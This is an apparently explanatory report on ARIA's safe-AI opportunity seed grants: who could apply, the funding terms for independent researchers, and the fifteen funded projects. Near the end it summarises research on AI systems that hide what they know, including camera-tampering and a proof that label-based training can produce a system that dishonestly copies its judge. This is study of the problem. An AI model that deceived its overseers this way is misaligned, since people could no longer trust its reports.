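# ARIA opportunity seeds as funding for AI safety researchers outside institutions

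## What the calls for proposals offered, and to whom

Opportunity seeds are research grants of £10,000 to £500,000 from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. In early 2025 ARIA invited proposals for seeds in "Mathematics for Safe AI", research that uses mathematics to make powerful AI systems behave as intended, and it later funded fifteen projects. Universities, companies, charities and individuals with no employer could apply. Public research money in Britain mostly goes to organisations, which then employ the researchers. A grant open to individuals therefore matters to AI safety, where some people work alone or in groups of two or three.

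### ARIA and its two kinds of funding

ARIA dates from 2023, was created by an Act of Parliament and was inspired by the US defence research agency DARPA (Lewin, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*, 2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds it. Individual scientists called Programme Directors choose much of its research. They typically serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026).

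A Programme Director first defines an opportunity space, a broad area of research that ARIA considers underexplored and ripe for breakthroughs. ARIA's *Funding* page describes two kinds of funding within that space. A programme is a coordinated set of projects with one goal and a total budget of £10 million to £100 million. An opportunity seed is a single project of up to £500,000 that fits the opportunity space but lies outside its programmes. Seeds are less structured than programmes, and ARIA hopes that some will inspire a later programme or earn further support. Reviewers inside and outside the agency comment on proposals, but the Programme Director chooses which to fund and must justify the choice internally.

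For Mathematics for Safe AI that person was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad". The idea behind the area has three parts, which can be illustrated with balancing an energy grid, one of the uses that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page mentions. Engineers first write a mathematical model of how the grid responds when, for example, demand jumps or a power station fails. They then write a specification, a precise statement of what must never happen, such as the frequency leaving a safe band. An AI system may propose any control software, but it must also supply a proof that the software meets the specification in every situation the model allows. A small, trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system or understand how it reached its answer. Dalrymple argued in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof is much harder for an AI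 system to cheat on than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. Proving in this way that a system meets a written specification is called formal verification. Its weak point is the model, because the proof doesn't cover anything the real grid does that the model leaves out.

ARIA's main investment in this idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The opportunity seeds were for any related work that the programme did not cover.

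### The 2025 call

ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), a call for proposals marked "Round 1", sets out the terms. ARIA initially sought to fund around ten proposals. Each project could receive between £10,000 and £500,000, including VAT and overheads, and ARIA expected most to cost less than the maximum. Projects could last up to two years, with no minimum length.

Applications opened on 14 January 2025 and closed at 13:00 on 11 February. ARIA planned to notify shortlisted applicants on 27 February, invite them to meet Dalrymple, and announce its decisions on 7 March. It then aimed to sign agreements within six weeks, which it recognised would be much faster than some organisations were used to.

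The core of the application was a proposal of no more than three pages, answering five questions:

- What do you want to do?
- Why is it of scientific or technological importance?
- Why hasn't it been done yet?
- How do you plan to make it happen?
- Why are you the right person or team to work on it?

The application took little work for a person with no grants office to help. ARIA hoped that nobody would spend more than two or three hours writing the first part, which it used to draw up the shortlist. It did not require preliminary data or published papers. The second part, completed online, covered the budget, two or three milestones, other sources of funding and why ARIA's money was essential. ARIA accepted rough estimates in this part.

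ARIA judged proposals as a whole against three criteria and did not score the answers one by one. It said it expected proposals to "spike", meaning that a proposal could be very strong on one criterion and weaker on another. The criteria were:

- **Importance and vision.** Would the applicant learn or demonstrate something important if the idea worked, and would good early results persuade ARIA to put in more money?
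- **Confidence that the applicant could deliver.** ARIA looked for deep knowledge of the problem, a well-considered plan and intrinsic motivation.
- **Relevance to ARIA.** The agency wanted work that was unlikely to happen without it, for instance because it was very speculative or because other funders neglected it. It also gave weight to projects that would bring new skills and backgrounds into the area.

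The third criterion should help researchers outside institutions, since few other funders can pay them. But a professor with an idea too unusual for the research councils could meet it just as well.

Much of the work that ARIA listed as in scope was technical. It wanted AI tools to help produce verified software on a larger scale, ways to verify hardware security, and benchmarks of how well AI systems prove theorems or translate informal mathematics into a form a computer can check. It wanted mathematical theories of how AI systems train and what they represent internally. It also asked for conceptual work on what "harm" means and how to define the boundaries of the systems people want to protect.

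Other items on the list needed no new mathematics. ARIA offered to pay for teaching material, such as videos, interactive tutorials and well-made blog posts, so that more engineers could use the results of Safeguarded AI. It also offered to pay for events and training to build a community around the subject. It invited good-faith criticism of the key assumptions behind both Mathematics for Safe AI and Safeguarded AI, including "adversarial collaborations", in which people who disagree design a study together. People who thought formal verification could never make advanced AI safe could therefore apply for funding to show why.

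ARIA ruled out ideas that were undifferentiated or likely to go ahead without its support. It also ruled out commercial products and any project whose applicant wanted exclusive rights to the results, because everything the seeds produced had to be open by default. Ideas that belonged in Safeguarded AI had to go to that programme's own calls, but it was hard to tell which ideas those were. ARIA's first example of a seed project it would be excited to fund was a small, self-contained prototype of the Safeguarded AI workflow, tried out on something like an Atari game. Applicants who were unsure where an idea belonged did not have to guess, because ARIA's general rules say the same person may apply for both seed and programme funding, and may send two different proposals to the same call.

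### Who could apply

ARIA accepted proposals from individuals, whom it defined as "those not affiliated with an organisation", and from universities, including their students, postdocs and staff. Research institutions, companies of any size, charities and public sector research organisations could also apply. ARIA welcomed people early in their careers or with atypical backgrounds, and project leads needed no particular seniority. It told these applicants that a CV mattered less than the idea and the drive to pursue it.

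Although ARIA removed the formal barrier and left the rest to Dalrymple's judgement, a track record could still help. In the fifth question, ARIA invited applicants to show their "niche expertise", and deep knowledge of a problem is easier to demonstrate with published work.

The time commitment could still keep independent researchers out. ARIA usually preferred project leads or other key researchers to spend at least 50% of their time on the project, and ideally 80%. That suits someone without a job better than someone who does safety research in the evenings. It wasn't a requirement, but a part-time applicant would have had to justify committing less time.

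The other condition was location, which is the condition most likely to exclude an independent researcher who meets all the rest. ARIA required the vast majority of applicants to do most of the project in the UK, which it defined as more than 50% of both project costs and staff time. Applicants based abroad could meet this condition by setting up in the UK or working with a UK organisation. Otherwise they had to persuade ARIA that the project was unique or compelling, or that the UK would miss out if it went unfunded, and explain how the country would benefit through economic growth, scientific innovation or quality of life. The opening pages of the 2025 document stated the rule more loosely, giving priority to people in the UK and to those willing to do "all or part" of the project there. In its 2026 calls ARIA dropped that phrase, asked throughout for the majority of the project to be done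 in the UK, and reserved funding abroad for "exceptional circumstances".

Every applicant also went through an identity check and a national security risk review. The terms that successful individuals then had to sign were less welcoming than the calls for proposals.

### The rolling call

After its first round, ARIA opened a single continuous call instead of running a second round in the same form. The call covered Mathematics for Safe AI and three other opportunity spaces, on climate, computing hardware and neural interfaces. ARIA's *Rolling Opportunity Seeds* (2026) is dated 28 January 2026, but people were already applying at the end of November 2025. In the document, ARIA tells those applicants that they will hear by the end of January 2026, as the only exception to its normal timetable. This exception makes most sense if the call had just opened, so late November 2025 is the most likely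 opening date.

The grant limits stayed the same, while the maximum length of a project rose from two years to three. Word limits totalling 1,150 words replaced the three-page limit. Applicants had 350 words to describe the research and its importance, and 200 words each on how the idea fitted or challenged the opportunity space, why nobody had done it, what steps they would take, and why they were the right people.

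ARIA reviewed proposals every month and aimed to answer by the end of the month after submission. It expected to sign a grant or contract within four weeks of a positive answer, on terms that it did not negotiate. For somebody living on savings, being able to apply in any month is better than having one four-week window without knowing whether another would follow. But ARIA also reserved the right to close any opportunity space to applications at any time. It gave no feedback to those it turned down, and a researcher working alone has fewer people to ask about a rejected proposal than one with university colleagues. Seed calls also lack the stage in ARIA's programmes where many applicants send in a short concept paper and learn from the reply whether a full proposal is worth writing.

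The selection criteria barely changed, except that in the rolling call the sentence about bringing new backgrounds into the area ends with a stray fragment, "not at a research organisation", apparently left over from an edit. Someone at ARIA may have considered naming people outside research organisations as a group the money should reach. The published criteria contain no such preference, and the fragment does not appear in the next seed call.

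The call stayed open for at least six months. ARIA's *Rolling Opportunity Seeds* (2026) advertisement was still on a jobs board on 20 March 2026, and ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page still had a link for applicants on 8 June. That page listed the same fifteen seeds as in early December, all from the 2025 call. ARIA has published no awards in this area from the rolling call, though it may have made some that it has not yet listed.

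### New directors and a new opportunity space

The leadership of the area changed while the rolling call was open. In November 2025 Dalrymple dropped Safeguarded AI's plan to select a dedicated team to develop specialised AI systems, because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the same abilities. By the end of April 2026 he had become the programme's Technical Advisor and handed the programme over to Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start. By August ARIA's site listed her as the "former Programme Director for Safeguarded AI". In late November ARIA's list of open calls still named her as the director responsible for one of them, although the programme's own team page showed no Programme Director.

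The opportunity space no longer exists either. Safeguarded AI and the fifteen seeds are now part of ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, a space about trust between people and machines, online and in the physical world, that launched in 2025. ARIA presents the fifteen there as "Nora's opportunity seeds", although they came from Dalrymple's call.

The new space had its own seed call, which ran from 18 June to 27 July 2026. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* (2026) lists the same grant limits, three-year maximum and welcome to unaffiliated individuals as in the rolling call, but the subject was very different. ARIA wanted ways to verify things in the physical world, such as molecules that keep a permanent record of changes inside living tissue, coatings that reveal a break-in through disturbed quantum states, and soft materials that log changes in their surroundings without a chip. The closest it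 came to the earlier area was a question about using mathematics to prove that a changing biological network stays within strict limits. A specialist in secure hardware might have found a place, but a theorist working on how AI systems form goals would have struggled to. Wazoku, a company that runs innovation contests, advertised the call to its network in *Trust Everything, Everywhere* and offered to act as the UK partner for applicants abroad, which is one way to meet the location rule without moving. ARIA had expected to fund about ten projects and chose eleven.

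### What is open in December 2026

Nobody can currently apply for a safe-AI seed. ARIA's *Funding* page listed no open seed calls in late November 2026, and on 4 December the banner on its *Trust Everything, Everywhere* page advertised only programme funding. ARIA wrote in June that a rolling seed call would follow the summer one, but it has not opened.

Two programme calls accept related work, both on a rolling basis with quarterly reviews. The Safeguarded AI call funds teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, so almost no one working alone could get it. It may also have little money left, since ARIA advertised £20 million for the call and has already committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects in the same part of the programme.

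The other call is for Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million on how AI agents can deal with one another securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page explicitly invites individuals to apply, and its fundamental research track covers formal AI security and open-ended "Bluesky" work. Grants on that track run from £100,000 to £3 million. Projects last three to eighteen months, with a chance of renewal, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing, which gave 31 October 2026 as the latest cut-off. If the quarterly pattern holds, the next will fall around the end of January 2027. For an independent AI safety researcher, this is the nearest substitute for a seed, but the smallest grant is ten times the size of the smallest seed and the work must serve the programme's goals.

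## What the funding agreement asks of a person without an employer

ARIA uses four funding agreements, and a successful applicant who works outside any organisation and is not a business signs the individual grant. Universities and other bodies that don't trade sign the Standard Grant. Businesses sign a Basic Research Grant if they seek only new knowledge, and a research contract if their technology is closer to practical use.

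The distinction between the forms comes from the Subsidy Control Act, which limits state support for businesses. Anyone who offers goods or services on a market is an "enterprise" for that activity, whatever their legal status and whether or not they make a profit. An independent researcher who also does paid consulting could be a business for the consulting and an individual for the research. ARIA advises anyone unsure which form applies to get independent advice, which a freelancer may have to pay for.

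ARIA's *Individual Grant Funding Letter* (2024) is a 35-page template. It shares much of its wording with ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024), the form for businesses, but omits some requirements, such as having a business bank account. ARIA does not negotiate its standard terms, so an individual's best chance of getting a better agreement is in the parts the template leaves open, above all the budget and how often they can claim.

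### Getting paid

ARIA reimburses costs after the recipient has paid them. At the end of each claim period, the researcher sends ARIA an invoice, with evidence for every item above £100. Under the individual grant, the claim is due by the fifth working day of the next month, and ARIA can refuse to pay one that is late or incomplete. ARIA must also be satisfied that the researcher did the work. It has 30 days to pay after approving the claim, but no deadline for approving it.

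Claims are usually quarterly, though ARIA may agree to monthly ones to help with cash flow. The individual grant has the same two options and no provision for regular advance payments, but an optional clause covers money ARIA has already provided under a "Letter of Intent" before the main agreement. An applicant with few savings could ask for such a letter, but ARIA has no obligation to agree.

Suppose a researcher has a £60,000 grant that runs for twelve months from 1 April, spends £5,000 a month, and receives ARIA's money one month after each claim period ends. Under quarterly claims, they spend £15,000 by the end of June and another £5,000 in July before the first payment arrives. That payment, of £15,000, reduces the amount they have advanced from £20,000 to £5,000. The amount rises to £20,000 again by the end of October and by the end of January. Under monthly claims, it peaks at £10,000.

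The most a researcher has to advance is their monthly spending multiplied by the total number of months in the claim period and the delay between its end and payment. Given the time allowed for submitting and paying a claim, an individual can't count on a delay much shorter than one month. If ARIA takes a few weeks to approve each claim, the delay is closer to two months.

| Claims | Peak advance, paid after one month | Peak advance, paid after two months |
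|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | £20,000 | £25,000 |
| Monthly | £10,000 | £15,000 |

So claiming monthly instead of quarterly lowers this researcher's peak unreimbursed spending by £10,000, whatever the delay. A small group with the maximum grant of £500,000 over two years would have a peak of about £83,000 under quarterly claims and a one-month delay.

The researcher can borrow in connection with the grant only with ARIA's written consent, and ARIA does not reimburse interest. They also cannot take a second grant for the same activities to cover the wait, because ARIA prohibits duplicate funding.

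Other funders have similar rules. The International Growth Centre, which funds economic research, also reimburses individuals in arrears, and its *FAQs about the Agri-SME Evidence Fund* strongly recommends contracting through an institution where feasible. Caution with public money is reasonable, since an individual who misspends an advance may have nothing left to repay. But paying in arrears favours people with savings, and having savings has little to do with being able to do good research.

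The individual grant also requires an independent auditor or accountant to certify that the researcher spent the money on the project. This is due within six months of the end of each financial year (1 April to 31 March), so a twelve-month project that starts in September needs two certificates. Businesses must also provide assurance after the funding ends, but the individual grant doesn't require this. Recipients can include the accountant's fee in their budget, though it could take a noticeable share of a £10,000 seed. ARIA's FAQs specify a "registered external auditor", which is narrower than the grant's wording, so it's worth asking ARIA who qualifies before hiring anyone.

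### The researcher's own pay

Most independent researchers' main cost is their own time, and ARIA's published rules are least clear about this cost. ARIA (2026) defines labour costs as salary plus the employer's National Insurance and pension contributions, and reimburses only actual costs. A person without an employer has no salary, payslip or employer contributions. The individual grant defines eligible spending as payments the recipient makes for the project, and people do not normally pay themselves. ARIA also allows no profit on grants.

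Read strictly, these rules would leave the researcher unpaid. ARIA can't intend that, since it invites individuals to apply and prefers project leads to spend most of their working time on the project. The most likely solution is to agree a monthly amount for living costs in the budget. The definition of eligible spending refers to what the parties agree in the funding letter, and ARIA can approve costs outside its usual categories if the applicant identifies them in the application and gets written approval before spending the money. ARIA may do this routinely for individuals, but it has published no standard rate or form of evidence, so an applicant should settle both before signing.

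The researcher must pay income tax and National Insurance from the funding, whatever the amount. Under the agreement, they are not ARIA's employee or worker, so they get no sick pay, holiday pay or pension from ARIA.

ARIA lets recipients add a standard overhead allowance of 25% of labour costs and 5% of all other costs without further justification. If ARIA accepted £40,000 as labour and the researcher spent £8,000 on computing, the allowance would be £10,400. That could pay for software, part of the running costs of a home office and an accountant. An individual gets the 25% only if ARIA treats their living costs as labour.

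Some costs are the researcher's own problem:

- **Spending before the start date.** ARIA (2025) said it could approve such costs in advance if the project needed them, for example to secure a key person. The 2026 rules no longer describe that option and list these costs as ineligible unless ARIA agrees otherwise in writing.
- **Setting up an organisation.** ARIA does not reimburse the cost of registering a company, opening its bank account or building its website.
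- **Looking for the next grant.** "Petitioning for additional funding" is on the list of prohibited spending, so a researcher should not charge ARIA for time spent on other applications.
- **Trying to change laws or regulations.** This matters to anyone whose safety research leads towards policy.

In return, ARIA pays 100% of eligible costs. Requiring recipients to find part of the money elsewhere would shut out most people working alone.

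### Results, reporting and changes of direction

The researcher owns everything new that the project produces. But under the 2025 call's open-release rule, ARIA by default requires them to publish written work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit (CC-BY), and software under two permissive licences that allow commercial reuse (MIT and Apache 2), so they cannot fund their next year by selling exclusive rights. Nobody can stop them using the work later, though, and public results are useful to a person without an institution's reputation to rely on.

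The individual grant also has a schedule on commercial exploitation, including a 0.25% royalty on sales if the recipient is incorporated outside the UK, but this is unlikely to matter much for work that anyone can copy for free. The publication terms are more relevant. The researcher must report publicly on the outcome within 18 months of the project's end, and must give ARIA notice before publishing any results, 30 days where practicable and never less than 48 hours. ARIA wants the notice so that it can discuss a patent, which makes little sense for research that has to be open.

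ARIA estimates that reporting takes three to five hours a quarter, about one of them in a meeting and the rest on a written update. It also holds an interview of about an hour once a year and sends a short questionnaire at the end. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also funds safety research, asks for monthly reports in its example grant agreement. ARIA rates each project red, amber or green, and expects many to spend much of their time at amber. Smaller projects may not need a detailed plan or a list of risks. ARIA's estimate may not include the time spent collecting receipts, which a person working alone must also do. They must keep the records for seven years after the funding ends, and ARIA can audit them at any point in that period.

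ARIA presents freedom as one of the main attractions of a seed. It tells applicants they may change their approach as they go, and it describes learning that a good idea doesn't work as an excellent result. ARIA says it designed seeds to be "light-touch" for this reason. The contract is stricter, because a recipient needs ARIA's written agreement to change the project's activities, and after a quarterly review ARIA may redefine the outputs, reduce the grant or end it. The researcher's actual freedom depends on how broadly the agreement describes the project. ARIA's drafting notes in the template ask for a description flexible enough to leave room for the recipient's own decisions, so a theorist would keep more freedom by not promising a particular theorem.

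In *Nature computes better*, a page of answers to applicants for a different seed call, ARIA said that recipients could move money between categories such as staff and travel as a project evolved, and would report the changes in regular forecasts.

### Insurance, liability and early termination

An individual may lack the insurance and lawyers that a university already has. ARIA requires "adequate insurance", including public liability cover, which pays out if the work injures someone or damages their property. For projects under £2 million, the template's suggested amounts are £5 million a year of public liability cover and at least £5 million of employer's liability cover. Unlike the business form, the template marks these amounts "if applicable", so someone who proves theorems at home and employs nobody has a good argument for leaving out at least the employer's liability cover.

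The agreement caps each side's liability to the other at the size of the grant, with exceptions that include fraud and breaches of data protection law. A researcher with a £60,000 grant could in principle owe ARIA £60,000, and without a company they would owe it personally. ARIA can also demand the whole grant back in cases of fraud or bribery, or if a court or other authority rules that the grant was an unlawful subsidy. Such a ruling could affect a researcher who had done nothing wrong, although it is unlikely for open research with no commercial side.

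Either party can end the agreement for any reason with 60 days' notice. If ARIA ends it, ARIA covers certain unavoidable costs, but the individual grant defines these as payments to subcontractors or other third parties for ending subcontracts, so they don't include the researcher's own lost income. According to ARIA's answers on the other seed call, it decided to add terms of this kind to its Standard Grant after an applicant reported an institution's worries about paying staff when a project stopped early. Such terms are less useful to a researcher who employs no one else. However, ARIA keeps paying PhD students it has agreed to fund for a full doctorate, even if it ends the project early.

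A long illness also puts the grant at risk, because ARIA can suspend, reduce or end it if the researcher is unable to work for more than six months.

### Working through an organisation

ARIA's *Guidance on Types of Organisations* tells people without an organisation ("unhosted" individuals) who apply together to choose one lead applicant, who receives the grant and passes on the money and the obligations to the others. The lead applicant is responsible for what the others do and has to advance their costs. ARIA suggests that people in this position consider tax advice, which may include advice on registering as a sole trader or a limited company.

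Setting up a company solves the payslip problem because the founder becomes an employee, whose salary and employer's contributions are eligible costs. The founder is also not normally liable for the company's debts. But the founder pays to set the company up, and the business version of the grant requires a bank account with "segregation of duties", which normally means that one person cannot both make and approve a payment. That is hard to arrange in a one-person company. A new company also has no money to cover its costs until ARIA pays. The founder can lend it their savings, interest-free, if ARIA agrees in advance, but in the £60,000 example they would still have to find much of the same £20,000.

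Founding a charity takes more work, because it needs trustees, who usually serve unpaid. But a charity can build up reserves from donations and use them to cover the wait. This is more useful to a group that plans to exist for years than to a person with a one-year project.

The other solution is for an existing charity, company or university to act as host, signing the agreement and employing the researcher. A host with healthy reserves can pay a salary every month and claim the money back later. It probably already has the insurance, accountants and payroll.

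A host is close to essential for some researchers from abroad. ARIA can support applications for the Global Talent visa, which would let them move to Britain and meet the rule that most of the work be done there. But this route requires them to be based at an approved UK research organisation, and some hosts don't qualify. ARIA also points applicants to other visas, but they would have to qualify for those without its endorsement.

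A researcher who works through a host gives up part of the grant and some independence. At ARIA's standard overhead rate, a £60,000 grant spent entirely on one person's employment would give £12,000 to the host and leave £48,000 for salary, employer's National Insurance and pension. Universities can charge their full economic cost instead, which may be a larger share. ARIA pays these overheads in full, but they count towards the £500,000 limit.

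The host also becomes the recipient in the researcher's place. It owns the results under ARIA's usual terms, though this matters less when the results are released openly. If a researcher named in the agreement leaves, the host must propose a successor or agree to transfer the grant. A transfer needs ARIA's approval and written consent from both organisations. Before the host signs, a researcher who expects to move on should ask it to agree to a transfer.

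## What the fifteen projects set out to do, and what they have produced

The fifteen projects range from checking the answers of timetabling software to working out mathematically what an agent is. ARIA's list gives their titles, leads and status but not their budgets, and the papers that acknowledge ARIA funding don't include amounts. Fifteen awards at the £500,000 ceiling would total £7.5 million, about an eighth of Safeguarded AI's budget. The real total is probably well below that, since ARIA expected most grants to be smaller.

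As of December 2026, Francis Rhys Ward's project is complete and the other fourteen are active. That fits the call's timetable, because a two-year project that began in spring 2025 would run until spring 2027. Alessandro Abate has replaced Agustín Martinez Suñé as lead of SafePlanBench. Both were listed at Oxford.

| Project | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-End Verification for Constraint Programming | Ciaran McCreesh | Proofs that a solver's answers are right |
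| Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification | Edoardo Manino, Mirco Giacobbe | Proofs about AI systems at the level of the hardware |
| FV-Spec | Mike Dodds, Ledah Casburn (Galois) | How well AI can prove ordinary software correct |
| SFBench | Jason Gross (Theorem, with Redwood Research) | A benchmark, probably for verified software |
| SafePlanBench & Logically Constrained Reinforcement Learning | Alessandro Abate | Planning and learning under safety rules |
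| Formalising and Mitigating the "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" Problem | Francis Rhys Ward | Getting AI systems to report what they know |
| Learning-theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda | Vanessa Kosoy (CORAL) | Learning in a world too complex to model fully |
| Singular Learning Theory for Safe AI Agents | Daniel Murfet (Timaeus) | How training shapes what a network learns |
| Dovetail Research | Alfred Harwood | Mathematical theory of agents |
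| Combining Physical and Intentional Stance for Safe AI | Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri, Nathaniel Virgo | When a physical system counts as having beliefs and goals |
| Human Inductive Bias Project | Chris Pang (Meridian) | How people generalise from few examples |
| Large Logic-based Expert Systems | Joar Skalse | Using language models to write large sets of logical rules |
| GFlowNet-Steered Probabilistic Program Synthesis | Sam Staton, Nikolay Malkin, Younesse Kaddar | Generating models of the world as short programs |
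| Extraction of Structured Knowledge from Language | Nikolay Malkin, Henry Gouk | Turning text into structured knowledge for science |
| SCRY-AI | Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus) | Automated estimates of risk |

### Verified software and hardware

A constraint solver takes variables and rules, such as a list of exams, the rooms available and which exams clash, and searches for values that satisfy every rule. Anyone can check a timetable it finds, but if it reports that none exists, the user has to trust thousands of lines of complicated code. McCreesh, at the University of Glasgow, works on solvers that also produce a proof of their answer, which a much simpler program can check.

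Suppose a solver has to give three variables, A, B and C, different values, and the only values available are 1 and 2. This is impossible, and the solver can prove it by addition. Let A1 be 1 if A takes the value 1, and 0 if it doesn't, and define A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2 in the same way. Each variable needs a value, so:

A1 + A2 ≥ 1  
B1 + B2 ≥ 1  
C1 + C2 ≥ 1

No two variables can share a value, so:

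A1 + B1 + C1 ≤ 1  
A2 + B2 + C2 ≤ 1

Adding up the inequalities for the three variables shows that the six numbers total at least 3, while adding up those for the two values shows that they total at most 2. These can't both be true, so no solution exists. The checker only has to confirm that the additions are right, however the solver searched. With 100 variables and 99 values, the proof would still need only 199 inequalities, even though there would be far too many combinations to try. *Justifying All Differences Using Pseudo-Boolean Reasoning* (Elffers, Gocht and colleagues, including McCreesh, 2020) uses inequalities of this type to justify a solver's reasoning about variables that must all differ.

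Proving that a list of solutions is complete is harder. The obvious method is to rule out each solution once the solver has found it, and then prove that no others remain. But solvers take some shortcuts that are safe only when one solution is enough. If X + Y = 1 and each variable can be 0 or 1, swapping X and Y doesn't change the problem, so a solver may add the rule X ≤ Y to reduce its work. It still finds X = 0, Y = 1, but it misses X = 1, Y = 0. Solvers also delete constraints to save memory, and deleting the wrong one could let in false solutions.

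*Proof Logging for Projected Enumeration (and Counting?) Problems in VeriPB* (McCreesh, Nordström and colleagues, 2026) solved this by marking the variables whose solutions must all be kept. A shortcut is allowed only if its justification leaves every marked variable unchanged. Swapping X and Y fails that test when both are marked. Adding a helper variable passes, because the proof can adjust the helper without changing the original variables. The team verified the theorems behind the method in a proof assistant, added the method to a checker whose code is formally verified, and produced verified lists of solutions for a range of constraint and graph problems. They describe the result as the first efficient toolchain to do this with formal verification. An earlier, more limited version of the checker had already been useful for a graph problem whose published results were wrong.

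ARIA is one of three funders that McCreesh lists on the paper, so the work can't be credited to the seed alone. The proof still depends on a correct translation of the user's problem into inequalities. *End-to-End Verification for Subgraph Solving* (Gocht, McCreesh and colleagues, 2024) had dealt with this for the task of finding one network inside another, and the seed's title suggests that McCreesh wants to do the same for constraint programming, where the rules are more varied. Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues at Delft and EPFL in Lausanne are also working on this problem, in *Formally Verified Certification of Constraint Programming Proofs*.

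This research remains useful despite progress in language models. The solver writes the proof, and the checker works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the solver. If anything, more AI-written solvers would mean more code that nobody has read closely.

Manino and Giacobbe's project extends verification to the hardware. One reason is that chips round numbers, so a proof that a neural network behaves safely in exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs.

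### Benchmarks for AI that writes proofs

Galois, a US research company, built FV-Spec to measure how well AI systems can prove ordinary code correct. Galois credits ARIA with the funding on its *FVSpec* page.

*FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) starts from property-based tests, which programmers write to check a general rule on many random inputs. For a function that sorts lists, the rule might be that the output is in order and contains exactly the items in the input. The team set out to take rules that working programmers had already written and ask AI systems to prove that they hold for every input.

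A 24-hour search of public Python code found 54,345 tests, but most were copies. This was largely because at least 42 repositories contained tests from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The public collection has 7,413 distinct tests from 497 repositories. Claude models then translated the code and the rules into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and left a gap where each proof should go. This worked for 2,623 tests, or 35%. The team kept several translations of many tests, so there are 9,415 challenges.

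They tested three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 100 challenges labelled easy and 100 labelled hard. On average the models solved 70% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones. A smaller Claude model had assigned the labels by predicting whether an agent would succeed, and its predictions matched Sonnet's results about 70% of the time.

The scores are difficult to interpret, because a correct proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. In 41% of the challenges, the Lean code has a placeholder instead of the function, so proving the theorem shows little about how the real program behaves. Other theorems are true but don't capture what the programmer intended. One test came from a program that collects alerts and replaces an old alert when a new one has the same reference. The Lean version only adds alerts to the end of a list, and the theorem states that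 adding the items of a list one by one gives the same list. Proving this shows nothing about whether new alerts replace old ones. Yet the translation got 0.75 out of 1 on the team's automatic measure of faithfulness, above the median of 0.65.

Within FV-Spec's subject, AI has advanced fastest at finding proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. The run took about 16 days and involved no human input after it started. Iris is public, so the models' training data may have included human proofs of the same lemmas, but the run was still far larger than FV-Spec's 200-problem trial. The three models that Dougherty and colleagues tested are no longer the newest, and newer ones would probably score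 higher.

Deciding what to prove has been harder. In *VeriBench*, coding agents had to write the theorems as well as prove them, and all three agents' theorems scored at most 0.11 out of 1 for coverage of the reference set. So the mistranslated alert test may illustrate the remaining problem better than the 49% score does. FV-Spec can stay useful after models have solved most of it, because Dougherty and colleagues also want good benchmarks for training, and Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argues that benchmarks influence what the leading AI companies try to improve.

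Two other seeds involve benchmarks. SFBench is a joint project of Theorem, a company that works on verifying software with AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Abate's project combines a benchmark for safe planning with logically constrained reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system for good results, but the system can sometimes earn more reward by doing something dangerous. With logical constraints, the designer also writes a precise rule, for example that a warehouse robot must never enter a loading bay while a person is in it. Training then favours behaviour that satisfies the rule.

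### Theories of learning and agency

Ward's project is about AI systems that have information the people supervising them lack. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, on the Alignment Forum, describes the standard example, in which a system predicts what cameras will show if it carries out a plan. Some plans involve tampering with the cameras so that the picture looks good whatever is really happening. The system has information about the tampering, but the people see only the picture. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report that information to them.

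Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated this problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They don't name a funder, but the subject is the same as the seed's and Ward is a joint first author. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable given what it has observed. A football referee who wrongly calls offside after relying on a linesman who is right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful.

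The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, honest answers and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. Trying to make the system honest by rewarding correct answers fails, however, because somebody has to judge which answers are correct. Suppose engineers train a system to say whether code has a bug, using only code they can judge correctly. The system could learn to say whether there is a bug, or to say what an engineer would think. Both earn full reward in training, but they give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineers to find, which is when the engineers most need an honest answer.

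The authors prove two results about this. If the judge makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will copy the judge and give dishonest answers. If the judge is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce a system that copies the judge. They prove the second result by constructing such a system, which does as well as possible on all the training data. A training method that selects systems only by their performance on that data therefore can't rule it out.

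The theorem shows that better labels can't guarantee honesty if developers judge an AI system only by its behaviour. This is less serious than the paper's title suggests. Real training methods may well favour some solutions over others, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome. It also doesn't cover methods that inspect the system's internals and base feedback on what they find, which the authors suggest trying. The result assumes that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true of a very advanced system. According to its title, the seed was meant to mitigate the problem as well as formalise it, but the paper offers no solution.

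Kosoy's research agenda starts from a different limitation, which is that much of learning theory assumes one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. This is unrealistic when the world contains other agents as complex as the learner, because the learner can't hold a complete model of them. Kosoy instead lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world and has the learner prepare for the worst in the rest.

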